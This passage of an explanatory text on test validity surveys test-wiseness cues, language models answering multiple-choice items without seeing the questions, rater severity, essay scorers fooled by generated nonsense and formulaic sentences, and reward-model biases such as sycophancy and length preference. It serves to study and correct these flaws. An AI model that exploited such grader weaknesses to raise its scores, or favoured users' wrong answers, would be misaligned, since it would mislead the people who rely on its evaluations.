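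Yang interviewed 23 people who had scored about one standard deviation above the mean on the test of test-wiseness and 17 who had scored about one below it, asking them to think aloud as they answered TOEFL questions. The high scorers looked for cues more persistently and used them more logically. They also did better on the questions, especially the susceptible ones, as one would expect if cues were helping them. But they knew more English too, so one can't tell from the study how much of their advantage came from test-wiseness alone.

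Test-wiseness is unusually hard to separate from knowledge of the subject when the subject is English. To see that "non-aggressive" and "peace-loving" mean the same thing, a learner needs the kind of vocabulary that an English exam is supposed to measure. Yang concludes that the TOEFL's format needs improvement if this mixture of cues and partial knowledge is irrelevant to the construct.

Tsuchihira found something similar in a smaller study of 67 Japanese university students. Their scores on Allan's test of test-wiseness correlated at 0.38 with their scores on a TOEFL listening section, after an adjustment for the skewed distribution of marks. If test-wiseness raised the listening scores, it accounted for about 14 percent of their variance. But students with better English may have understood Allan's test better. Tsuchihira translated the questions into Japanese to reduce this effect, but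 acknowledged that reading ability might still explain some of the correlation.

### The dispute over a general skill

If people who are good at spotting grammatical cues are also good at spotting similar options, test-wiseness is a general trait, and a single test of it could identify the people whose scores are inflated. If the skills are separate, who benefits will depend on which cues a particular examination contains.

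Diamond and Evans (1972) tested 95 pupils aged about 11 or 12 on their use of five cues: longer right answers, words shared by a question and an option, grammatical clues, similar options, and giveaway words such as "always" and "never". Scores on the five subtests correlated with one another at only 0.02 to 0.33. They concluded that test-wiseness was a set of separate skills, each specific to a cue.

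Harmon, Morse and Morse (1994) tested 173 undergraduates on seven cues and got a very different result. They used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many scores by a smaller number of underlying factors, and found two factors. One covered precise options, long options and grammatical cues. The other covered absurd options and questions that give away the answers to other questions. The two factors correlated at 0.72, and a single-factor model also fitted the data.

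These correlations aren't directly comparable. Diamond and Evans correlated raw subtest scores, which contain luck. Harmon and colleagues estimated the correlation between the underlying factors after allowing for the luck in the individual subtests. Luck pushes raw correlations towards zero, because good luck on one subtest has nothing to do with good luck on another. A standard formula, the correction for attenuation, reverses this effect:

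corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one subtest × reliability of the other)

Suppose two cue subtests have reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.30, and their scores correlate at 0.20. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.20 / √(0.25 × 0.30), or about 0.73. Even if both subtests measured exactly the same skill, their raw scores would correlate at only about 0.27. Someone who concluded from the 0.20 that the two skills had little in common would be badly wrong.

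Reliabilities this low are common in the field. The four subtests in Rogers and Bateson's test had reliabilities of 0.16 to 0.36, and other researchers have reported figures as low as 0.08. One reason is that the subtests are short. A six-question subtest with a reliability of 0.25 would need about 72 questions to reach 0.80. Educated guessing lowers reliability further, because a test-taker who uses a cue to eliminate two of four options must still guess between the other two.

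The correction shows only that a general skill could lie behind Diamond and Evans's results. With only 95 pupils, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.39. Dividing that range by 0.27 gives corrected values from about 0 to well over the maximum possible correlation of 1. Their subtests may also have been more reliable than those in the example, which would make the correction smaller.

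Published reliabilities offer another way to check, because the reliability of a whole test depends partly on how strongly its subtests correlate. Woodley (1973) gave 259 adult insurance students a 30-question test on three of the four cues that Rogers and Bateson used. For each test, one can estimate what the overall reliability would be if the cue skills were unrelated and if they were identical, then compare both estimates with the reported reliability.

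| | Rogers and Bateson | Woodley |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reliability if the skills are unrelated | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Expected reliability if they are one skill | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Reported reliability | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Implied correlation between skills | about 0.3 | about 0.7 |

The results are approximate because the calculation assumes that all questions are equally variable and that Woodley wrote ten for each cue. They suggest that the skills overlap in both groups, but much more among the insurance students. Perhaps those students differed more from one another in reading or general reasoning, skills that would help with every cue.

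*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (Harvill, 1985) also provides evidence of some overlap between the skills. Each version of the test had 24 questions, four on each of six cues, and its reliability among 39 new medical students was 0.65. If the six skills had been unrelated, each four-question subtest would have needed a reliability of about 0.83 to produce that result, which is implausibly high for so few questions. But the questions had medical content and the scores correlated with course grades, so the overlap may reflect medical knowledge or general ability.

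Other findings suggest that test-wiseness is several skills. In Harmon and colleagues' study, two of the seven cues didn't belong to either factor, possibly because students scored close to chance on them. The correlation of 0.72 therefore describes only the other five. When the same researchers reanalysed earlier data from 181 undergraduates, two factors fitted better than one. Rogers and Yang (1996) suggested that the two factors differed in whether a cue required partial knowledge. For example, a pupil may need some biology to see that an option is absurd, but none to see that one option is longer than the others.

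The answer also depends on how broadly "test-wiseness" is defined. Nguyen (2003), in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*, found the definitions in the literature as inconsistent as the names, which include "testmanship" and "test sophistication". Nguyen's own questionnaire on test-taking strategies had 11 dimensions, but it measured what people said they knew about strategies, so it can't show how many separate abilities they use when they exploit a cue.

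Test-wiseness seems to be several partly related skills. The studies are too small and their subtests too unreliable to show how closely the skills are related. Some of what the skills have in common may be reading ability, reasoning or knowledge of the subject.

### A cue that people may not notice

Researchers are still finding new cues. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, tested whether people tend to write more about the right answers than the wrong ones. Among Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, for example, Paris is the most widely discussed. A test-taker who always chose the most familiar name would do well if examiners tended to ask about familiar things.

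To measure how prevalent each answer option was, Zotos and colleagues searched a large collection of text for passages related to a question's options, without using the question itself. They assigned each passage to the option closest in meaning and counted the passages for each option. They did this for university questions in biological psychology and immunopharmacology and for a public set of science questions. With Wikipedia as the collection, always choosing the option with the most passages gave scores up to 9.0 percent above the random-guess baseline.

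How common a term was in the texts didn't consistently match how recognisable people found it, so human test-takers may be unable to exploit this cue fully. A language model might exploit it better because it learns from huge quantities of text, though the study didn't test this. If it can, test-wiseness may help one kind of test-taker answer a question but not another.

### Answering without the question

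Hiding part of a test is a simple way to look for cues. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990) tested undergraduates on reading questions without the passages. The students still scored well above chance, and those who did well tended to have high verbal SAT scores. *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) described it as reasonably well established that people can answer some reading questions without the passage, even on carefully constructed tests. Powers and Leung (1995) found that one method was to choose answers consistent with the other questions about the same passage.

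Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, did a more extreme version of this experiment with 12 language models, showing them only the options and not the question. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects, mostly at college level) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects). In one condition the models answered immediately, and in the other they first wrote out their reasoning.

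All 12 models scored well above chance. GPT-5 did so most strikingly, choosing the right answer to 55.7 percent of the ARC questions without seeing any of them. Results for six of the other models on the two easier benchmarks, where guessing would give about 25 percent, were as follows:

| Percent correct from the options alone | ARC, immediate | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, immediate | MMLU, with reasoning |
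|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 | 48 | 42 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 54 | 47 | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46 | 53 | 43 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 52 | 46 | 49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43 | 44 | 40 | 39 |
| Command R | 45 | 44 | 39 | 40 |

Reasoning improved accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw just the options, compared with 25 when they also saw the questions. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its score only slightly.

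To find out how the models were choosing, Balepur and colleagues read 180 pieces of written reasoning by three models on ARC and identified five strategies:

- recalling facts about the options
- eliminating options that were false
- looking for patterns among the options
- guessing the missing question
- using shallow cues

In one case, a model used a shallow cue, choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a model reasoned that trees were the only renewable resource, guessed that the question asked for one, and chose trees.

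The models' guesses about the missing questions were often good. On ARC, a guess matched the meaning of the real question 83 percent of the time when the model went on to choose the right answer, and 9 percent of the time when it chose a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 percent. The odds of a right answer on ARC were roughly half as high when shallow cues were present. No strategy clearly predicted success or failure on MMLU.

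This evidence depends on the written reasoning being related to how the models chose their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked this in several ways. Another model could predict the chosen answer from the reasoning more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers altered the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer, the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks make the reasoning useful evidence, but they can't prove that it describes the whole process.

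Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question is therefore not always using a shallow trick. To reconstruct the question about trees, a model has to know which resources are renewable and work out what an examiner would probably ask about them. Rogers and Bateson found something very similar in human test-takers, who combined partial knowledge with a feature of the options.

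However, a strategy can take skill and still be irrelevant to the construct. A school science test is supposed to measure knowledge of science, such as the fact that trees are renewable. Reconstructing missing questions also takes knowledge of how examiners choose options, and using it to infer that one unusual option is probably the answer is outside the construct. If several options had stood out in different ways, the same knowledge of science would have been much less useful.

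Models also may not use these strategies to the same extent when they can see the question. On ARC and MMLU they did far better with the question than without it, so cues in the options can't explain most of their success. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered immediately scored about the same with or without the question, so the options might explain much of their success there. The gap between their scores with and without the question widened when they reasoned first.

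Several of the same researchers later tried to separate shallow shortcuts from reconstructed questions on a larger scale. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counts a question as having a shortcut if models can choose the right answer from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. In TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83 percent of the questions from the options alone, but only 6 percent counted as having shortcuts.

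The 6 percent may be too low. Balepur and colleagues also estimated that 47 percent of TruthfulQA's questions appear online. A model that saw one of these in training might recognise the options and recall the question, and the method would count this as a successful reconstruction. The earlier study found no guesses that matched the original wording exactly, but it couldn't rule out such leakage either.

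Shortcuts defined this way had little effect on comparisons between models. When the researchers removed the affected questions from 12 benchmarks, the ranking of ten models stayed the same. But those models' overall accuracy ranged from 53 to 88 percent, and most of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too wide for a modest gain from shortcuts to change the order.

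## How does the grader add irrelevant variance to a score?

The cues in a multiple-choice test come from whoever wrote the questions. Marking the test takes no judgment, because each answer either matches the key or doesn't. But a grader has to judge how good an essay or spoken answer is, and the grader's habits also affect the score.

### What human markers add

Suppose two teachers split a class's essays between them at random, and one gives 4 marks fewer than the other for the same work. Half the pupils score 2 marks below the average of the marks the two teachers would give them, and the other half score 2 marks above it. This difference in strictness adds 4 (2 squared) to the variance of the scores.

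Whether differences in teachers' strictness are construct-irrelevant variance or luck depends on how the school assigns essays for marking. If each teacher marks the same pupils all year, the differences recur and a retest can't reveal them. If the school reshuffles the essays every time, getting the strict marker is bad luck, which averages out over many essays. If one teacher marks everything, strictness adds no variance.

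Researchers call such habits rater effects. According to the guest editorial *Rater effects*, severity, the tendency to score too low, is generally considered the most pervasive and damaging. Another is central tendency, in which a rater gives mostly middling scores. A teacher who gives nearly everyone 3 out of 5 shrinks the differences the school wanted to see. A third is the halo effect, in which a rater gives similar scores on distinct criteria. A teacher who enjoys a pupil's style may also give her high marks for evidence.

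The halo effect can make marking seem more reliable than it is. Suppose a teacher marks essays on argument, evidence, organisation and style, and these four qualities correlate at 0.4 in the pupils' work. If the marks reflected only the work, the usual estimate of reliability, based on the consistency of the four marks, would be 0.73. If the teacher's general impression pushes the correlations between the marks up to 0.7, the estimate rises to 0.90, even though the marks are now a worse measure of each pupil's strengths and weaknesses.

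Eckes, who studied the raters of TestDaF, a German-language examination, describes rater effects as systematic variance that comes from the raters and not from the people they rate. These effects are therefore irrelevant to the construct. The raters were much less consistent across criteria than across examinees, though as a group they showed no gender bias.

Markers may also respond to features of the work that are not part of the construct. The *Standards* give the example of handwriting, which is irrelevant when the marker is supposed to assess an essay's content. When scores depend on judgment, the *Standards* call for evidence about how markers reach them, including whether they apply the intended criteria. A school could type out a sample of handwritten essays and have teachers mark both versions. If the untidy essays gain more from typing than the neat ones do, handwriting was affecting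 the marks.

### Separating the marker from the work

Comparing two teachers' average marks doesn't show which is stricter, because one may have had weaker essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which builds on the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, give its basic form:

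ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a piece of work gets the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the next lower score. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the higher score over the lower. B is the pupil's proficiency, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the severity of the rater, and Fₖ is how hard it is to get from the lower score to the higher one. All four are measured on the same scale, in logits.

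For example, a pupil with a proficiency of 1.0 might attempt a task with a difficulty of 0, where the step from a score of 3 to a 4 has a difficulty of 0.5. If the rater is lenient, with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are 1.0 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. If the rater is strict, with a severity of 0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the two scores are equally likely. Once the school has estimated the rater's severity, it can work out what score the pupil would probably have got from an average rater.

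A computer program finds the values that best fit all the scores. It needs links between the raters, such as essays that several of them have marked. Without these links, low marks could mean a strict rater or weak pupils, and we couldn't tell which from the data.

Niu and colleagues applied the model to human ratings of an AI system's safety, using 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a language model into unsafe answers. The same five people rated every conversation on six questions, such as whether it contained misinformation, answering no (0), unsure (1) or yes (2). The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, a gap of 2.49 logits. For the same conversation and question, the odds of choosing one answer over the next lower one were therefore about 12 times as great for the rater at one end of this range as for the rater at the other.

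A "severe" rater in this model is one who gives low scores. A low score meant finding little harm, so the most severe of the five raters was the most forgiving of the AI.

Each rater applied a fairly consistent standard, but pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer only 28 to 63 percent of the time. Niu and colleagues point out that people can legitimately differ about what is harmful, so if the construct is harm as a varied public sees it, some of this disagreement is relevant variance. The severity estimates are only rough, because the model treats the six questions as measures of a single quality and they didn't behave that way.

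Rater effects can differ a lot even within one assessment. Zhai, Haudek and colleagues used the model on a video-based test for science teachers in *A Framework of Construct-Irrelevant Variance for Contextualized Constructed Response Assessment* (2021). Rater severity added little irrelevant variance to a task about analysing students' thinking, but a substantial amount to a task about responsive teaching.

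The model compares raters with one another, so it can't detect a habit they all share. If every rater marks down untidy handwriting, the lost marks lower the pupil's estimated proficiency. Niu and colleagues also warn that raters can agree closely while sharing a bias.

### Essays written to fool a machine

Marking every essay with a single computer program removes differences in severity between markers, but the program's response to particular features of the essays can still add irrelevant variance.

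Ellis Page developed the first automated essay scoring system in the 1960s. Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Page distinguished the quality a marker cares about from a measurable proxy for it. A computer couldn't judge whether a writer had chosen apt words, but it could count how many of them were not on a list of common words. E-rater, a later program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), took much the same approach. It measured vocabulary partly by the length and rarity of the words, and organisation and development by the number and length of the essay's sections. It then combined these measures using weights that ETS chose to match human readers' scores as closely as possible.

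Perelman, a critic of automated scoring, compares such proxies to the bookshelves in a house. A large library suggests that the owner is well read, but anyone can buy books for display.

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested how easily people could exploit the proxies. They asked specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low, and human readers scored the same essays. The National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring, reported the results in its 2013 statement *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Human readers came within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, while e-rater came within one point of the readers 65 percent of the time. Because the writers were trying to cause errors, the 65 percent figure doesn't show how accurate e-rater is on ordinary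 essays.

Most of the large errors were scores that were too high. Some essays got the top score of 6 from e-rater and very low scores from people because they repeated whole paragraphs, or used key phrases from the question without the required analysis. E-rater scored other essays too low because they had subtle transitions or many literary allusions. In Messick's terms, the program created construct-irrelevant easiness for some writers and construct-irrelevant difficulty for others.

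*Stumping e-rater* (Powers and Burstein, 2014), a chapter on the same research, reports that later versions included flags for essays of this kind. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates created the BABEL Generator, a program that turns up to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its essays contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration" and received a 6. Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a practice version of the GRE, an American entrance examination for graduate schools. None scored below 4, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the 1,000-word limit.

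Candidates can't run the generator during an examination, and ETS researchers later developed a flag that recognises its output. But an updated e-rater still scored the flagged nonsense essays mostly between 3 and 5, depending on the examination. The flag identifies bad essays from one source, but it doesn't make the score depend on meaning. It is less clear how much an ordinary candidate could gain from the same tricks. An ETS study found only a modest benefit from substituting longer and rarer words, though it replaced just 5 percent of the words in each essay.

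On one GRE essay, e-rater also scored real candidates from mainland China over half a point higher than human raters did, on average. ETS researchers suggested that some candidates had memorised long passages, which people would recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater would reward as well-structured prose. Perelman suggests that the gap also arises because e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the".

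By contrast, e-rater gave African American candidates lower scores than human raters did, which Perelman connects with how well it detects non-standard verb forms. Whether those lost marks are construct-irrelevant depends partly on whether the examination is meant to measure the use of standard verb forms.

Human scores are also imperfect, so outside evidence helps. NCTE describes a 2002 study in which Powers and several of the same colleagues compared human and e-rater scores with students' grades in writing-intensive courses, their accomplishments as writers and similar measures. The human scores correlated better with these measures, although the correlations were low for both.

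### A scoring system that ignores spelling

More recent systems may still reward repetition. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, tested an essay grader built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Appending a copy of an essay to itself raised the score by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tried the same trick on a different kind of system and got the opposite result. Both work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test they studied. The test is meant to measure personal and professional skills like collaboration, using 30 questions about hypothetical situations, such as a dispute between two friends leading a group project. A language model looks for signs of the relevant skill in each answer, and a regression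 formula combines its findings into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan built the system from 26,571 answers that trained people had rated.

The experiment used 545 answers by 318 students, covering all 30 questions and the full range of scores. The researchers made one kind of change to every answer, rescored them all, and repeated this for each kind of change. They report the effects as Cohen's d, which is roughly the average change in score divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was about 1.2 points, so a d of 0.1 means an average change of about 0.12 points.

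| Change to the answers | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| Repeating the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Adding a sentence that names the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Adding a summary of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Adding a formulaic sentence | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Random errors in 30 percent of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 40 percent of characters | 2.24 | −0.70 |
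| Pairing the answer with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pairing the answer with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Length alone did not raise scores. The summary of the situation made answers 77 percent longer but barely changed their scores, and repeating the whole answer lowered the score by 0.29 points. This system differs from Ravindran and Choi's in both design and purpose, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the opposite results.

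The formulaic sentence, a promise to approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational and non-judgmental way, raised the average score by 0.17 points. It also reduced the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan accept that such a sentence may contain some relevant information, because it describes how the student would behave. But a student who has memorised it can add it to any answer without thinking about the situation.

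Random spelling errors in up to 30 percent of the characters had very small effects on scores, which fell sharply only from 40 percent, when the text was close to unreadable. Walsh and Ivan also had a language model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English. Versions about six school grades apart in reading level got very similar scores. The most complex versions scored 0.33 points higher than the simplest, which were ten grades lower. That could reflect a slight preference for sophisticated writing, but the simplest versions were also shorter and may have lost some content.

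These results count in the system's favour only because writing quality was irrelevant to the construct. A student can be good at collaboration and bad at spelling. But a writing test is partly meant to measure spelling, vocabulary and organisation. If a system grading that test gave nearly the same mark after random errors in 30 percent of the characters, the same results would be evidence of construct underrepresentation.

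### What reward models respond to

Developers fit reward models, like essay-scoring programs, to human judgments, and both may learn whatever features went along with those judgments. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark, for five kinds of bias and tried to correct these biases.

| Bias | Test | Result | Effect of the correction |
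|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong answer with a concise or a verbose right one | An older model favoured verbose answers; several newer ones penalised them | Smaller bias |
| Overconfidence | Add an expression of doubt to the right answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average | Smaller bias in all five |
| Answer order | Move the right answer among the options | Differences of 2 to 28 percent between positions | Smaller bias in three |
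| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer | The models favoured the user's answer 24 to 63 percent of the time | No reduction without a cost elsewhere |
| Style | Compare rewards with how typical a text is of a particular language model | Correlations of about 0.1 on average, and up to 0.4 | Too complex for this method |

The length test used school mathematics problems. The concise right answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the verbose right ones 477. If only correctness mattered, a reward model would choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was concise or verbose. The older model did no better than chance when the right answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose, so a test using only verbose right answers would have made the model look good at mathematics.

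The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and several of these models ended up with a bias toward brevity. They sometimes rewarded a concise wrong answer more than a verbose right one. Brevity might deserve some reward in other settings, but the construct here was correctness.

For the sycophancy test, Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. Its errors on the test therefore can't be explained by an inability to identify the correct answer.

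The correction works on a reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers that a final step converts into the reward. For length, the researchers averaged the representations of verbose right answers and those of concise right answers, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the representation changes with length. They removed the part along that direction from every answer's representation.

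Suppose a grader computes its reward from two numbers, one that tracks length and one that tracks quality, by adding half the first to the second. A long answer with the numbers 3 and 4 gets 5.5, while a better, shorter one with 1 and 4.5 gets 5.0. Setting the first number to zero for both answers changes the rewards to 4.0 and 4.5, so the better answer gets the higher reward.

The method works less well when the unwanted feature is mixed up with something useful. Agreeing with the user is right when the user is right, and Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as less agreement with correct ones. They had similar difficulty with confidence. They labelled answers as low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence mainly on questions they got right. The full-strength correction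 raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently by removing useful information along with the bias.

The correction lowered overall accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent at worst. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The correction removed most of the measured length bias, so the remaining mistakes must have had mainly other causes.

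### A test with two halves

Most of these experiments change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the score stays the same. A grader that gave every answer the same score would pass all of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore test judges in two ways. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct and change it when an edit changes the construct. They measure each half separately:

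invariance = share of construct-preserving edits that leave the verdict the same

responsiveness = share of construct-changing edits that change the verdict

A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and no responsiveness, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting the measures separately.

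The construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a drug may reduce pain in adults over 60. Changing "adults over 60" to "adults" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes it stronger. Either edit should change the verdict, but making the wording more formal should not.

Three people checked what the edits did, so that no language model decided which verdicts ought to change. They read 478 edited pairs without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept the edits on which a majority agreed: 246 that took the claim further beyond the evidence and 96 that did not. They dropped two kinds of supposedly harmless edit, padding and added detail, because the readers disagreed too often about whether these changed the claim. The invariance figures therefore cover format, register and word order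 but not length.

A judge can often gain responsiveness by giving up some invariance. To compare seven judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a grade, converted the grades into verdicts with an adjustable cut-off, and set the cut-offs so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

| | Invariance | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 1 | 1 |
| Judge that never changes its verdict | 1 | 0 |
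| Average of the seven judges | 0.945 | 0.319 |
| Most responsive (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Least responsive (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.979 | 0.093 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 32 percent of the edits that mattered and about 6 percent of those that didn't, but they still missed roughly two thirds of the changes that human readers had confirmed. Llama 4 Scout had one of the two highest invariance scores and the lowest responsiveness, so a test of invariance alone would have ranked it near the top.

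A judge may detect a change and still return the same verdict if its grades are too coarse. The strict invariance requirement also limits responsiveness. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better.

The judges were better at detecting a wider scope than greater strength, with average responsiveness of 0.383 and 0.262. They were worst at detecting a deleted hedge, such as "may", which changed the verdict only 21 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues' reward models, by contrast, reacted too strongly to an added expression of doubt. The two findings are compatible because the graders and tasks were different, but both concern words that readers use to judge how far to trust a claim.

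The two halves correspond closely to Messick's two threats. A judge that changes its verdict because of formatting adds construct-irrelevant variance, while one that overlooks a deleted "may" fails to cover part of the construct, and making it more consistent wouldn't necessarily help. Walsh and Ivan's experiments included both halves, because they also paired answers with the wrong questions, which should lower the scores and did. But that is a much larger change than deleting one word, so their system might still miss finer differences in how well students collaborate.

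Developers more often evaluate a judge by how well it agrees with existing labels, such as people's votes between pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess the preferred answer in four public sets of pairs, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. The predictors matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in a benchmark called MT-Bench, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A judge could therefore agree with many of those votes without assessing the quality of the answers.

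RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2, had a rule meant to stop reward models from succeeding by favouring long answers, but always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7 percent of its pairs. The predictors did worst on RM-Bench, at 54.7 percent. Its designers wrote every pair of answers at three levels of style, so style alone gave little help in finding the better answer.

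## What happens to a score when people are rewarded for raising it?

The writers who fooled e-rater did so because researchers asked them to. A teacher whose pay or reputation depends on her pupils' scores has her own reason to look for a test's weaknesses, and she has a whole school year to use them.

In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz (2015) quotes a 1951 warning by E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardised achievement tests. Lindquist expected continued use of a test to weaken the link between its scores and the abilities people cared about, because whatever the test measured would tend to become "the real objective of instruction". Scores had few direct consequences at the time, but American states later began to use them to decide who could graduate, which schools to reward and how to rate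 teachers.

Koretz studies the resulting score inflation, in which scores rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject does. Score inflation is related to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Scores can become inflated without any change to the test. A test asks only a small sample of the possible questions about a subject, which works because pupils who do well on the tested topics usually do well on the others too. In an earlier example, a pure algebra test correlated at 0.97 with mathematics as a whole, provided that pupils kept learning geometry. If the school drops geometry to make time for algebra, the old evidence for the test no longer applies.

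Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, accept Koretz's conclusion that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions can't justify using a test for accountability. They also criticise the habit of treating accountability as a second stage, with test developers collecting evidence about pupils' scores and leaving users to find out whether the scores still mean the same thing once the test is used for accountability.

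### Four ways to gain six marks

*Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) classifies ways of preparing pupils for a test by their likely effect on what a gain in scores means. Supporters of accountability hope that teachers will spend more time teaching, work harder or find better methods, all of which should produce real learning. Teachers can also raise scores by reallocation, coaching or cheating. Reallocation means shifting time and effort to what the test covers from what it doesn't. Coaching means preparing pupils for details of the test that don't matter to the construct, such as the format of the questions.

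Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe the difference using two sets of weights. They call anything that affects either the score or the conclusions people draw from it a performance element. An element's test weight is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. Its inference weight is how much the element matters to the construct. If the score and the construct are both simple weighted sums, then:

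inflation = the sum, over all elements, of (test weight − inference weight) × change in performance

Suppose that mathematics is half algebra and half geometry, so each has an inference weight of 0.5. The test gives algebra a weight of 0.8 and geometry 0.2. It also gives a weight of 0.2 to skill with the format, which has an inference weight of 0. Four classes then each gain six marks:

| Teacher's response | Change in algebra | Change in geometry | Change in format skill | Change in score | Change in mathematics |
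|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | +6 | +6 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Reallocation | +10 | −10 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| Coaching | 0 | 0 | +30 | +6 | 0 |
| Altering answer sheets | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

Nobody could do this calculation for a real school, because people rarely agree on exact inference weights. But the table shows why we can't tell good teaching from the alternatives by a gain in scores alone.

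In the second class, the improvement in algebra is real. The error comes from treating the total as a measure of mathematics. Koretz and Béguin point out that reallocation therefore doesn't fit the usual notion of construct-irrelevant variance. It is an example of construct underrepresentation, the other threat to validity that Messick describes. The test always gave geometry too little weight, but this did little harm until a teacher had a reason to exploit it.

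Coaching on the format exploits construct-irrelevant variance, specifically what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. For example, a preparation book for a Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem usually had whole-number answers. A pupil who has memorised them can find the missing side of a triangle without understanding the theorem. This makes even the marks for that one topic too high, whereas reallocation leaves the marks for each topic accurate.

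Coaching that raises every pupil's score by the same amount, like a generous marker's extra marks, adds no variance within a year's scores, but it distorts the comparison with last year's class. An ordinary validity check may miss this. In Kentucky, according to Koretz, the correlation between the state test and a national assessment held steady while the state's scores became severely inflated.

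### Predictable questions

Reallocation and coaching both depend on knowing roughly what will be on the test. Koretz describes research with Holcombe and Jennings on the mathematics tests of New York and Massachusetts from 2006 to 2008. Over the three years, the share of the official content standards that appeared on the tests ranged from 58 percent in New York's eighth grade to 90 percent in Massachusetts's. One New York standard, about angles and parallel lines, came up six times in four years. Another, about representing numerical information in different ways, never came up, so a teacher could neglect it without lowering her pupils' scores.

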